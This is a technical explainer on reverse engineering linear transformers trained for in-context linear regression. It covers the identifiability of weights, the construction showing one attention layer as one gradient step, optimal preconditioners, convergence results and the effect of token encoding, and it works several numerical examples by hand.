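# Reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by trained linear transformers

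## What is a linear transformer, and what in its weights can be read?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and uses an operation called attention to update each token with information from the others. Most current language models are transformers. A linear transformer keeps only the attention layers and removes the softmax, the nonlinear function inside attention. Researchers train linear transformers on small mathematical problems, most often fitting a linear rule to a handful of examples, and then try to read from the trained weights which algorithm the network has learned. They choose this model because its whole computation consists of matrix products, which they can write out by hand and compare term by term with textbook algorithms.

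Reverse engineering a linear transformer is a form of mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and parameters that produce a network's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with behavioural interpretability, which treats the network as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set. Reverse engineering a linear transformer is an unusually complete case of mechanistic interpretability because the analyst starts from the weights and ends with an explicit algorithm.

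### From attention to a product of matrices

The tokens are column vectors e_1, e_2 and so on. An attention head has four weight matrices. The key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q give each pair of tokens a score, (W_K e_j)^T (W_Q e_i), which determines how strongly token j affects the update to token i. The value matrix W_V maps token j to a value vector, and the projection matrix W_P maps the result back into the coordinates of the tokens. In a standard transformer, the softmax exponentiates the scores for token i and divides the exponentials by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head adds the weighted sum of the projected values to token i instead of replacing the token, which is called a residual connection.

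Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, omitted the softmax, so that the raw scores weight the values directly. One head then adds to token i

W_P Σ_j ((W_K e_j)^T (W_Q e_i)) W_V e_j.

The score equals e_j^T W_K^T W_Q e_i. With the query-key product Q = W_K^T W_Q and the value-projection product P = W_P W_V, the sum becomes Σ_j (e_j^T Q e_i) P e_j. Each score is a single number, so it can move to the right of its vector: P e_j (e_j^T Q e_i) = P (e_j e_j^T) Q e_i. Neither P nor Q depends on j, and only the middle factor remains under the sum. With G = Σ_j e_j e_j^T, the head adds

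P G Q e_i.

A layer adds the contributions of its heads, so a layer with heads k = 1, 2, ... replaces e_i by e_i + Σ_k P_k G Q_k e_i. It multiplies every token by the same matrix, I + Σ_k P_k G Q_k, which depends on the prompt only through G. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) defines a linear transformer as a stack of such layers, without the full architecture's layer normalisation and multi-layer perceptrons (small networks that process each token separately). Some papers also divide the update by the number of examples, which doesn't change what the network can compute.

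With this regrouping, computation grows linearly with the length of the sequence instead of quadratically, because G has a fixed size however long the prompt is, and a computer can form it once and apply it to every token. Engineers use this in large models, but the layers they call "linear attention" usually have additional parts. Vladymyrov and colleagues point to a line of work that uses kernels or random features to bring the running time close to linear. Such layers pass keys and queries through a feature map before multiplying them. Many also divide by the sum of the scores, and several newer designs have gates, which shrink earlier contributions to G by factors computed from the tokens. With any of these additions, the layer no longer has the form P G Q e_i, so the algebra below does not directly apply.

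### One layer is a cubic polynomial

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* that linear attention, despite its name, is a nonlinear function of its input even without the softmax. G contains products of two token entries, and Q e_i brings in a third. Every number that a head adds to a token is therefore a sum of products of three token entries, with coefficients that come from P and Q.

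The smallest case shows all of it. Let each token hold two numbers, an input x_j and a label y_j, and let a last token (x_q, 0) stand for a question whose label the network should supply. Write S_xx, S_xy and S_yy for the sums of x_j², x_j y_j and y_j² over the examples. These are the entries of G. If P has the bottom row (p1, p2) and Q has the first column (q1, q2), one head changes the label slot of the question by

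(p1 q1 S_xx + (p1 q2 + p2 q1) S_xy + p2 q2 S_yy) x_q.

The three coefficients determine the layer's output for every possible prompt. Softmax attention has no such finite list of coefficients, because it uses exponentials and a quotient to compute the output from the tokens.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues use the same observation to show that, for inputs of higher dimension D, a layer makes the same prediction as a two-layer linear network whose input is D² cubic features. Each feature is an averaged product of a label, an input coordinate and a coordinate of the question. The result holds for the regression task described below when some weights start at zero. In a run with D = 4, 31 examples and 8 heads, the loss curves of the two networks coincided.

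The polynomial's degree grows exponentially with depth. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) shows that l such layers without residual connections give a polynomial of degree 3^l in the tokens, which is 9 for two layers and 81 for four. Residual connections add terms of lower odd degree. Reading an algorithm from the expanded form of an 81st-degree polynomial is impractical, so analysts follow a deep network one layer at a time, where each step is again P G Q e_i.

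### Which parts of the weights are identifiable

Many settings of the four matrices compute exactly the same function. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, states that an observer can infer a property of the parameters from the network's function only if every parameter setting with that function has the property. Before interpreting a trained matrix, an analyst therefore has to know which changes to it would leave the function the same.

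For any invertible matrix C, replacing W_K by C W_K and W_Q by C^-T W_Q, where C^-T is the inverse transpose, leaves every attention score unchanged because the two changes cancel in W_K^T W_Q. Henry and colleagues prove that this is the only freedom in the keys and queries when the rank of Q equals the head dimension (the number of rows of W_K). *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) shows that, similarly, applying an invertible matrix to the projection and its inverse to the values leaves their product P unchanged. A zero in W_K is therefore not evidence of anything, since a rotation C could make it nonzero without changing any output. This freedom is narrower in today's language models. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), rotary position encodings and key heads shared by several query heads generally rule out arbitrary mixing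 of keys and queries, though both still allow simple rescaling.

Multiplying P by a number s and dividing Q by s also leaves P G Q unchanged. Since s can be negative, even the sign of P alone carries no information. Von Oswald and colleagues note this and correct for it before they compare trained weights with theoretical ones. The same rescaling changes the output of softmax attention, because a larger Q concentrates the attention weights on fewer tokens.

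Henry and colleagues prove that, for a single head and a sequence of at least two tokens, the function the head computes determines P and Q up to rescaling. The theorem excludes the layer that always outputs zero, and it has one exception, when both P and Q have rank one. The two-number example above is such a case. If p2 = q1 = 1 and the other entries of P and Q are zero, the head scores examples by their inputs and copies their labels. If instead p1 = q2 = 1 and the other entries are zero, it scores examples by their labels and copies their inputs. Both versions add S_xy x_q, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart, although verbal descriptions of their mechanisms would differ completely. When inputs have two or more dimensions, the exception covers only a negligible set of weights.

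The formula of Henry and colleagues also gives the dimension of the space of functions that the head can compute. For tokens with 11 entries and full-size matrices, this space has 241 dimensions, 121 for each of the two products minus one for their shared scale. The four raw matrices hold 484 numbers, so about half of what they contain is arbitrary.

Heads add a further ambiguity, since they enter only through the sum Σ_k P_k G Q_k. Exchanging two heads, or splitting one into two that each write half as much, doesn't change the sum. Vladymyrov and colleagues work out the case where every P_k and Q_k is diagonal, with one value for all input coordinates and one for the label. Each head then has four parameters, so eight heads have 32, but the layer's function depends only on four sums of products across the heads. An account of what "head 3" does in such a model is of little use unless it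 still holds when the work is redistributed among the heads.

Which weights affect the prediction also depends on where the prediction is read. In a one-layer model, it is a single number in the label slot of the question token. Zhang, Singh and colleagues identify the blocks that don't affect this number: all rows of P except the last, and the last column of Q, which is multiplied by the 0 in the question's label slot. The trained values in these blocks therefore don't show how the model predicts. In a deeper network, most of these blocks do affect the prediction, because later layers use what earlier layers wrote into the tokens.

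Henry and colleagues describe another freedom in deep networks without residual connections, where one layer can transform its output by an invertible matrix and the next layer can undo it. A residual connection prevents this because it passes each token through unchanged, and a linear attention layer can add only cubic terms, so the layer cannot apply a change of basis to the token itself. The coordinates therefore keep their meaning from layer to layer, so we can describe an entry of P or Q as acting "from label to input" or "from input to label".

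For these reasons, researchers compare products of the matrices, with the scale fixed, rather than the raw matrices. Many theoretical papers merge the matrices from the start and train P and Q directly. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) still uses such a model, with the softmax removed, keys and queries merged, and the label included as an extra coordinate of each token.

### The test task

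In-context learning is a network's ability to improve its predictions from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) defines it formally. A model in-context learns a class of functions up to error η if, for every small ε, there is a prompt length beyond which its expected loss on a new function from the class is at most η + ε.

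The standard class is linear functions. For each prompt, the experimenter draws a new weight vector w, usually from a normal distribution, then draws n inputs x_j and computes labels y_j = w^T x_j, sometimes with noise. The tokens are e_j = (x_j, y_j). The query token (x_q, 0) comes last, with its label set to 0, and the network should produce w^T x_q in that slot. (Several papers read out the negative of the slot, which only flips a sign in the weights.) Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, and others apply a mask that keeps the query token out of the sum G, which makes the prediction of one layer exactly linear in x_q. Training minimises the average squared error over prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues used 10 examples with 10-dimensional inputs in most of their experiments, and they drew new tasks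 at every training step. Memorising a particular w doesn't help because it is never reused, so the weights have to hold a procedure for estimating w.

A replication published in ICLR Blogposts (2024) found that linear transformers do learn this. The models had one to five layers, each with a single head and no normalisation, embedding layer or feed-forward part. Their test error fell as the context grew and as layers were added.

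Three classical procedures serve as standards for comparison. Below, S_xx denotes the matrix Σ_j x_j x_j^T and S_xy denotes the vector Σ_j y_j x_j. Both are blocks of G.

Least squares finds the w that minimises Σ_j (y_j − w^T x_j)². If S_xx is invertible, the solution is S_xx^-1 S_xy. Ridge regression adds the penalty σ² w^T w, which pulls the estimate towards zero and changes the solution to (S_xx + σ² I)^-1 S_xy. When w comes from a standard normal distribution and the labels carry noise of known variance σ², ridge regression is the best available estimator. Gradient descent approaches the minimum in steps. For the loss (1/2n) Σ_j (w^T x_j − y_j)², the gradient is (S_xx w − S_xy)/n, and each step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η from w. Starting from w = 0, the first step gives w = (η/n) S_xy.

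They differ on a toy prompt with examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and query 4, where S_xx = 5 and S_xy = 15.

| Procedure | Estimate of w | Prediction at x_q = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 15/5 = 3 | 12 |
| Ridge regression, σ² = 1 | 15/6 = 2.5 | 10 |
| One gradient step from 0, η = 0.2 | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 | 6 |

One gradient step predicts (η/n) S_xy^T x_q, a cubic expression in the tokens that a single layer can compute. Least squares involves the inverse of S_xx, which is not a polynomial, so a finite stack of these layers can come close to it on typical prompts but cannot equal it on all of them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett explain a weakness of a single plain step. If the inputs have covariance Λ, the step's prediction is close to a multiple of x_q^T Λ w, which is far from x_q^T w when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The usual remedy is a preconditioner, a matrix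 that multiplies the gradient to even out progress across directions.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Linear transformers do gradient descent" can mean three things. The weakest is that the network can express the algorithm, meaning that some setting of the weights makes it run. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this for a single gradient step with a construction, a set of weights written down by hand. Ahn and colleagues wanted to go further because transformers can implement a great many algorithms, each of which needs particular weights, and training by non-convex optimisation may never find those weights.

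Whether training finds the algorithm depends on where the loss has its minimum and whether the optimiser reaches it. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that, for the data distribution it considers, every global minimiser of a one-layer model's loss implements one gradient step. Ahn and colleagues give a global minimum for Gaussian inputs of any covariance, which implements a preconditioned step. Neither result shows that an optimiser reaches the minimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that, for one layer with merged matrices, gradient flow (an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches a global minimum from a suitable random start.

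Merging the keys and queries makes no difference to reading the weights, but it does change how the model trains. Zhang, Singh and colleagues compared merged keys and queries with separate ones of rank one. Given at least D heads, the two models can express the same functions. When the merged model is trained from small initial weights, its loss stays on a plateau and then drops abruptly once. The separate model's loss passes through a series of plateaus, and its training dynamics have 2^D fixed points in function space, compared with two for the merged model. If training stops early on one of those plateaus, the separate model approximately performs regression on only the leading principal components of the inputs, which is a different algorithm from the one it would have learned by the end of training.

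The most specific claim is that a given trained model runs the algorithm, and supporting it requires examining that model. Von Oswald and colleagues examined a trained one-layer model and found that the trained products matched their construction after they corrected for scale. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in the missing block of a low-rank matrix. In the setting without communication or size limits, Q and P were almost diagonal, with three numbers per layer. They used these numbers to write an update rule, ran it beside the network, and compared the two after each layer. The mean squared difference per entry stayed below 6 × 10^-4, averaged over 10 training runs.

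Such a comparison covers only the prompts on which the researchers ran it. Comparing weights can show more, because two layers with the same polynomial coefficients give the same output on every prompt, including prompts unlike any in training. But trained weights match only approximately, and because the polynomial is cubic, making the inputs and labels ten times larger makes the effect of a small error in one layer's coefficients a thousand times larger.

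## What does one trained attention layer compute?

A single layer of linear attention, trained on linear regression tasks, makes nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent from w = 0. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction shows how the weights carry out this step. Three theoretical papers from 2023 explain why trained weights match the construction for Gaussian data and give a formula for the step size.

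### One gradient step written as weights

The construction uses tokens (x_j, y_j) that hold an input and its label together; other token formats need other weights. With d coordinates for the input and one for the label, it sets

W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0], W_V = [0 0; w_0^T −1], W_P = (η/n) I.

A semicolon separates the rows of blocks, η is the learning rate, n is the number of examples, and w_0 is the weight vector from which gradient descent starts. The key and query matrices remove the label, so the score between example j and the query is the inner product x_j^T x_q. The value matrix removes the input and writes w_0^T x_j − y_j in the label slot, which is the error that the starting weights make on example j. The head therefore adds to the label slot of the query

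(η/n) Σ_j (w_0^T x_j − y_j) x_j^T x_q.

The gradient of the squared loss at w_0 is (1/n) Σ_j (w_0^T x_j − y_j) x_j, so the added number is η times the inner product of this gradient with x_q.

For w_0 = 0 the two products become very simple. Q has the identity in its input block and zeros elsewhere, and P is zero except for −η/n in its bottom right corner. To follow P G Q e_q, read from right to left:

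- Q leaves the query token (x_q, 0) as it is.
- G turns it into (S_xx x_q, S_xy^T x_q).
- P discards the first block and multiplies the last entry by −η/n.

The label slot started at 0, so it now holds −(η/n) S_xy^T x_q. Reading it out with the opposite sign gives (η/n) S_xy^T x_q. This equals w_1^T x_q, where w_1 = (η/n) S_xy is the estimate after one gradient step from zero.

The prediction has a minus sign because the layer applies the same update to every token. Each example's label y_j becomes y_j − w_1^T x_j, the part of the label left over after the first step, and the query's slot, which starts at zero, becomes −w_1^T x_q. If w_0 were nonzero, that slot would need to start at −w_0^T x_q. The layer changes the labels rather than storing w_1 in any token, and the loss of the old weights on the new labels equals the loss of the new weights on the old labels.

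The formula (η/n) Σ_j y_j x_j^T x_q can also be described without gradients, as a sum of the labels, each weighted by how well its input aligns with the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. Both descriptions fit one layer equally well because they describe the same formula, so a single layer cannot provide evidence for preferring either. Von Oswald and colleagues prefer the gradient description because it extends to several layers, where each layer works on the labels that the previous one has changed.

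### A prediction by hand

The examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) follow the rule y = 2x, so the right answer for the query x_q = 3 is 6. With n = 3 examples and input dimension d = 1, the best step size for standard normal inputs is n/(n+d+1) = 3/5 = 0.6, by a formula derived below. The corner entry of P is then −0.6/3 = −0.2.

| Example | Score with the query | Score × label | Label after the layer |
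|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 6 | −0.4 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 24 | −0.8 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 6 | 0.4 |

The third column adds up to 36, so the layer predicts 0.2 × 36 = 7.2. Gradient descent gives the same result: S_xy = 2 + 8 + 2 = 12, so w_1 = 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 and the prediction is 2.4 × 3 = 7.2. The last column shows the labels after the layer has subtracted 2.4x. Their signs have flipped because the step went too far.

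The layer overshot because the inputs in this prompt are larger than average. Since every label is 2x, S_xy equals 2 S_xx, and the layer predicts the right answer multiplied by η S_xx/n. For standard normal inputs, S_xx/n is 1 on average, but here it is 6/3 = 2, so the factor is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. On a prompt with average inputs, the factor would be 0.6, and the layer would predict 3.6 instead of 6. The layer usually undershoots, because it overshoots only when S_xx exceeds 5, which happens for about 17% of prompts with three standard normal inputs.

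Least squares would divide S_xy by S_xx = 6 and get exactly 2. The layer instead multiplies S_xy by 1/5 on every prompt, because that number is fixed in its weights. Training can therefore only find the constant that works best on average across prompts.

### The trained weights beside the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained all four matrices of one head with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, on batches of 2,048 new tasks. They drew the input coordinates uniformly between −1 and 1 and added no noise to the labels. Every weight started close to zero. For comparison, they built a second layer from the construction and chose its η by a line search over 10,000 tasks.

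To remove the free scale between P and Q, they divided the trained Q by the mean β of its diagonal and multiplied P by β. After this correction, heat maps of the two products looked like the construction. Q was close to the identity with a zero in the last diagonal position, and P was close to zero everywhere except in the last diagonal position. With 10-dimensional inputs, the prediction depends on 121 entries of the two products, which training could have set in many ways. In the construction, only 11 of them are nonzero (the corner of P and ten equal entries on the diagonal of Q), and after the scale correction the step size is the only quantity left to learn.

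The two layers also made nearly the same predictions, and averaging the corrected weights with the constructed ones did not change the loss. When the experimenters drew inputs from a wider range than in training, the errors of both layers rose together. Both layers were overshooting, as in the worked example but on a larger scale, which least squares would not do.

Applying either the trained layer or the constructed layer repeatedly, which amounts to taking many steps with the same η, made the loss diverge. Gradient descent diverges on a prompt when η times the largest eigenvalue of S_xx/n exceeds 2, and an η tuned for a single step can be too large to meet this condition for convergence. When von Oswald and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.75, both layers reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions. The replication in ICLR Blogposts had to lower the factor to 0.70.

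The same replication replaced the line search with a formula. For each task t, let s_t = Σ_j y_j x_j^T x_q be the unscaled sum that the layer computes, and let y_t be the right answer. The best learning rate η is n Σ_t y_t s_t / Σ_t s_t², which is n times the slope of an ordinary regression of the answers on the sums. The formula agreed with the line search and took about 10 milliseconds instead of 10 seconds. The trained layer has no separate parameter for η, but at every context size in the experiment, its loss converged to that of the constructed layer with the best η.

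A layer that matches one step of gradient descent only partly solves the task. With 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, least squares gives exact predictions. For the uniform inputs of this experiment, the formula gives η ≈ 1.5, and the best single step still leaves about half the squared error of always predicting zero.

### The optimal preconditioner

Ahn and colleagues calculated which weights minimise the expected loss of one layer. They assume noiseless labels, a weight vector w from a standard normal distribution, and inputs from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The optimal layer has the form of the construction, but with a matrix A in place of η times the identity:

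A = ((1 + 1/n) Σ + (tr Σ/n) I)^-1.

Here tr Σ is the sum of the input variances. The layer predicts (1/n) S_xy^T A x_q, which is the prediction after one gradient step from zero with A as the preconditioner. Along an eigenvector of Σ with variance λ, the step size is 1/((1 + 1/n) λ + tr Σ/n). For isotropic inputs (Σ = I), every variance is 1 and the trace is d, so the step size is 1/(1 + 1/n + d/n) = n/(n+d+1) in every direction.

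A one-dimensional calculation shows why the best step size η is smaller than 1. Let m = S_xx/n. The layer predicts ηm times the right answer, so its relative error is 1 − ηm. For standard normal inputs, m has mean 1 and m² has mean 1 + 2/n. The expected squared relative error is 1 − 2η + η²(1 + 2/n), which is smallest at η = n/(n+2). With three examples, the best η is 0.6 and the expected squared error is 0.4. Setting η = 1 would give the right answer on average, but the expected squared error would be 0.67 because the layer overshoots badly on prompts with large inputs. Each further input dimension adds 1/n to the coefficient of η², since its contribution to the labels acts like noise when the layer estimates the other coordinates of w.

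For example, suppose two input coordinates have unequal variances, 4 and 1, and each prompt has 10 examples. The step sizes are 1/(4.4 + 0.5) = 0.20 and 1/(1.1 + 0.5) = 0.63. On average the layer then recovers 82% of the first coordinate of w and 63% of the second. With 100 examples the shares rise to 98% and 94%, and A comes close to Σ^-1. Ahn and colleagues interpret the trace term as a regulariser whose strength depends on the sample size, since the term matters most when n is small and the inputs vary a lot.

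Someone reverse engineering the layer can therefore learn about the training data from the input block of Q. The inverse of this block is proportional to (1 + 1/n) Σ + (tr Σ/n) I, so the block has the same eigenvectors as the training covariance Σ. However, the theorem shows only that these weights are a global minimum, and it doesn't rule out other minima that compute something else.

### Why no other function of the layer does better

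*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* closes this gap for isotropic inputs and noisy labels, because its main theorem covers every global minimum. The proof also shows why a gradient step is the best choice.

For a given prompt, the layer predicts u^T x_q for some vector u. With fixed weights, each coordinate of u is a weighted sum of the entries of G. The best possible vector is the ridge regression estimate ŵ, which the layer cannot compute. Minimising the loss therefore means choosing the weights that bring u closest to ŵ on average.

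Two symmetries determine what the layer computes. If w and all the noise terms change sign, the labels and ŵ change sign too, but S_xx and S_yy stay the same. Both versions of the prompt are equally likely, so S_xx and S_yy are uncorrelated with ŵ and cannot help predict it, which leaves only S_xy. Rotating the inputs also leaves the distribution of tasks unchanged, so the average of S_xy ŵ^T must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The best choice therefore weights all directions equally and has the form u = c S_xy for a single number c, which is a gradient step from zero.

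The theorem gives c as the average of ŵ^T S_xy divided by the average of S_xy^T S_xy. For noise of variance σ², these averages give c = 1/(n+d+1+σ²), so the learning rate is n/(n+d+1+σ²). Noise of variance 1 would lower the learning rate in the worked example from 0.6 to 0.5. Without noise, the formula matches that of Ahn and colleagues.

The proof also shows that the loss of any one-layer model equals a constant plus the average squared distance between u and c S_xy. For standard normal queries, a trained layer's loss therefore exceeds the minimum by exactly the mean squared difference between its predictions and the gradient step's. If the loss has reached the minimum, we don't need to compare the predictions separately on this distribution.

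Extra heads don't change the result. With several heads, u is still a weighted sum of entries of G, and the difference between ŵ and c S_xy is uncorrelated with every entry. A second head can still make training easier. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, the loss of single-head layers dropped suddenly at a time that depended on the random seed, and a second head reduced this instability.

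These arguments make the match between trained and constructed weights less surprising, because a single layer can form only a few kinds of sums and the symmetry of the data rules out most of them. Finding a gradient step in one trained layer shows that training works well on this problem, but it is weak evidence that a network that could implement more algorithms would also learn gradient descent.

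### Does training reach the minimum?

The loss is not convex in P and Q, so an optimiser could stop short of the global minimum. The convergence theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett rules this out for gradient flow on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. The theorem assumes noiseless labels, Gaussian inputs with a fixed covariance and standard normal w.

The theorem also requires particular initial weights. P starts with a single nonzero entry, in its bottom right corner. Q starts at zero outside its input block, which holds a random positive semidefinite matrix. The entry and the block have the same magnitude, below a bound that depends on the input covariance. From there, gradient flow converges to weights with the preconditioner A of Ahn and colleagues. The proof uses a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds how far the loss is above its minimum by the squared length of the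 gradient, so the gradient cannot vanish along the path before the loss reaches the minimum.

In the setting of the worked example, with one-dimensional inputs and three examples, only two weights change. Apart from the sign convention, their product v is the learning rate, and it obeys

dv/dt = 2v (1 − 5v/3).

This is the logistic equation. Its solution approaches v = 3/5 = 0.6, the step size used above. When v starts close to zero, it grows slowly at first, so the loss stays nearly flat before it drops. Von Oswald and colleagues observed sudden drops with a similar shape, but they trained four separate matrices with a different optimiser and did not establish the cause.

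The theorem also determines the relative scale of Q and P, which the layer's output does not. Gradient flow keeps the norms of the two products equal because they start equal, so the final Q and P contribute equally to the size of the preconditioner. The scale correction with β is necessary for networks trained in other ways.

The theorem assumes a starting point that already has part of the construction's structure. Outside the input block of Q, every entry that is zero in the construction starts at zero and stays there throughout training. The input block is the only place where training has to turn a random matrix into the preconditioner. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave convergence from other random starts to future work. In the experiments, all entries started at small random values, and the trained weights still matched the construction. The optimality theorem covers part of this gap,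 because with isotropic Gaussian inputs it applies to any minimum, however training reached it.

### When the assumptions fail

The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues use uniform inputs rather than Gaussian ones, so none of these theorems covers them. The symmetry argument still works, because it uses rotations only to show that one averaged matrix is a multiple of the identity. For independent uniform coordinates, swapping coordinates and flipping their signs is enough to show this. The optimal layer is therefore still a plain gradient step, and only the step size changes, because the uniform distribution has different moments.

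The optimal preconditioner also depends on the distribution of w. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* has a second theorem for inputs with covariance Σ and weight vectors with covariance Σ^-1, so that every input direction contributes equally to the labels. The optimal preconditioner is then an exact multiple of Σ^-1, without the trace term. For the variances 4 and 1 and 10 noiseless examples, such a layer recovers 77% of both coordinates of w on average, instead of 82% and 63%. An analyst therefore can't infer the input covariance from Q without knowing how the experimenter drew w. If w had a nonzero mean, the sign-flip argument would fail, and terms with S_xx or S_yy could become useful.

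Changing the labels has much less effect. A third theorem in the same paper covers labels generated by random nonlinear functions instead of a linear rule. The distribution of these functions must be unchanged by rotations and by a change of sign, as it is for neural networks of any depth with independent standard normal weights in the first and last layers. With isotropic inputs, the optimal layer still takes one gradient step on the linear regression loss, possibly with a different learning rate. Finding this algorithm in the weights therefore does not prove that the training tasks were linear.

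Zhang, Frei and Bartlett examined how a trained layer behaves when test prompts differ from training prompts. Their layer divides its sums by the number of examples in the current prompt. Even if the labels follow an unfamiliar or nonlinear rule, the layer comes close to the best linear predictor, as long as the inputs have the same distribution as in training and both training and test prompts are long. Multiplying all inputs, including the query, by c makes the prediction about c² times the right answer for long prompts. Least squares doesn't make this error, so rescaling the inputs is a simple way to tell the two algorithms apart.

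Longer test prompts do not remove all of the error. The preconditioner contains the training length N, and it stays the same when the test prompt has a different length M. A layer trained on three one-dimensional examples has the step size 0.6, and with an unlimited number of test examples it would still predict only 60% of the right answer. In general, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett bound the expected squared error by

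(d+1) tr Σ/M + (1 + 2d + d²κ) tr Σ/N²,

where κ is the condition number of Σ, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The first term vanishes as the test prompt grows, and the second depends only on training.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed mathematically that the layer still learns one fixed preconditioner when each training prompt has a newly drawn diagonal covariance. Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the layer does not learn to adapt its step to each prompt. When the variances come from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and all prompts are long, the step size is 1/3. For a prompt whose inputs have variance λ in every coordinate, the layer then predicts λ/3 times the right answer, which is correct only for λ = 3. The average prediction is a third of what it should be. Training produces a small step because prompts with large inputs produce the largest errors.

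The restriction to one layer is the hardest to remove. A second layer receives inputs and labels that the first has already changed, so its output can depend on S_xx in the current prompt. Trained networks with several layers use this to outperform plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues call the algorithm they learn GD++.

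## How does the token encoding decide what the weights look like?

The token encoding is the rule that assigns each number in a task to a coordinate of an input token. Every entry of P or Q connects two coordinates, so it has a meaning only if both coordinates have one. When each token holds an input x_j and a label y_j in fixed slots, both products split into four blocks:

P = [P_xx P_xy; P_yx P_yy], Q = [Q_xx Q_xy; Q_yx Q_yy].

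In P, the first letter is the slot the head writes to in the receiving token, and the second is the slot it reads from in the attended token. P_yx is therefore the flow from inputs to labels, and P_xy is the flow from labels to inputs. In Q, the first letter belongs to the attended token and the second to the receiving token, so Q_xy multiplies the attended token's input by the receiving token's label. The weights for one gradient step from zero use only Q_xx and P_yy, so the head compares inputs and copies labels.

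### A rotation hides the pattern

Larger models usually multiply each token by a learned embedding matrix E before the first layer. The layer then receives E e_j instead of e_j, and G becomes E G E^T. To compute the same function in the new coordinates, the layer needs the products

P' = E P E^-1 and Q' = E^-T Q E^-1,

because the factors of E cancel in P' (E G E^T) Q' E e_i = E P G Q e_i.

The layer in the worked example above had P = [0 0; 0 −0.2] and Q = [1 0; 0 0], and it predicted 7.2 for the query 3. If E rotates the tokens by 45 degrees, so that E = (1/√2) [1 −1; 1 1], the products become

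P' = [−0.1 0.1; 0.1 −0.1] and Q' = [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5].

The original products had six zeros among their eight entries, and the new ones have none. But the rotated layer adds about (5.09, −5.09) to the embedded query, and rotating this back gives (0, −7.2), as before. Someone who saw only P' and Q' would have no reason to say that the head compares inputs and copies labels. Each matrix still has rank one, since a change of basis doesn't affect rank.

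An analyst who knows E can undo the change. Suppose a readout matrix U maps the final tokens back to the coordinates of the task. The output of a one-layer network is then U E e_i + (U P' E) G (E^T Q' E) e_i, so the analyst can read U P' E and E^T Q' E. This works even if the embedding has many more coordinates than the task. In a deeper network with such an embedding, one layer can write along directions that E never uses, and a later layer can read them. The analyst then also needs products that combine weights from both layers, such as E^T Q'_2 P'_1 E.

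The residual connection keeps the coordinates the same from layer to layer but doesn't determine which coordinates are used. If training also sets the embedding and the readout, the whole stack can work in an arbitrary basis.

A small change in the encoding can change the weights. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives an example with tokens (1, a_j, b_j) and a head that writes the sums of the a_j and the b_j into every token. The head's P has two ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the tokens are (1, a_j, a_j + b_j) instead, the same output requires an additional −1 in P to remove the a_j from the third coordinate, even though the task is the same.

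### One token or two for each example

Most of the regression experiments avoid these problems by using no embedding and joining each input and its label in one token. This choice also determines what a layer can compute. The product e_j e_j^T of a joined token contains y_j x_j, which is how S_xy gets into G.

Language models receive their data differently, since a question and its answer occupy separate tokens. If each example is split into the tokens (x_j, 0) and (0, y_j), no token contains both numbers, so the block of G that held S_xy is zero. Adding layers doesn't help if the network has no information about token order. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) produce the same four tokens as the examples (1, 4) and (2, 2), so the network must make the same prediction for both prompts.

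Positional codes, which are extra coordinates that identify a token's place in the sequence, solve this problem. Von Oswald and colleagues give a construction in which one attention layer uses them to join neighbouring tokens. Each token has the form (c_j, p_j), where c_j is its content and p_j is a unit vector with a 1 in position j. Let S be the shift matrix with S p_j = p_(j+1). The copying head has

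Q = [0 0; 0 S], P = [0 0; I −S^T].

It changes token j in three steps:

- Q turns the token into (0, p_(j+1)).
- G turns this into (c_(j+1), p_(j+1)), because the code p_(j+1) is orthogonal to the codes of all other tokens.
- P turns this into (0, c_(j+1) − p_j).

Adding the result to (c_j, p_j) gives (c_j, c_(j+1)). The token has replaced its own positional code with the content of the next token, so each input now has its label beside it. (The paper prints the same shift matrix in both places, but P needs its transpose.)

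By the same rule, each label token copies the input that follows it. Von Oswald and colleagues consider this useful for language, where any token and the next one could form an input-output pair. For regression, they suggest a second head that erases the label tokens by subtracting each from itself.

They then trained a two-layer attention-only network on alternating tokens to see whether it would learn to copy. Its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent rather than two, as one would expect if the first layer only joins the tokens. Training took about ten times as long as with joined tokens, and how long it took varied greatly between random seeds. They also measured how strongly the first layer's output at each token depended on the other tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped to the level of gradient descent, the output began to depend on the next token but still not on the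 others.

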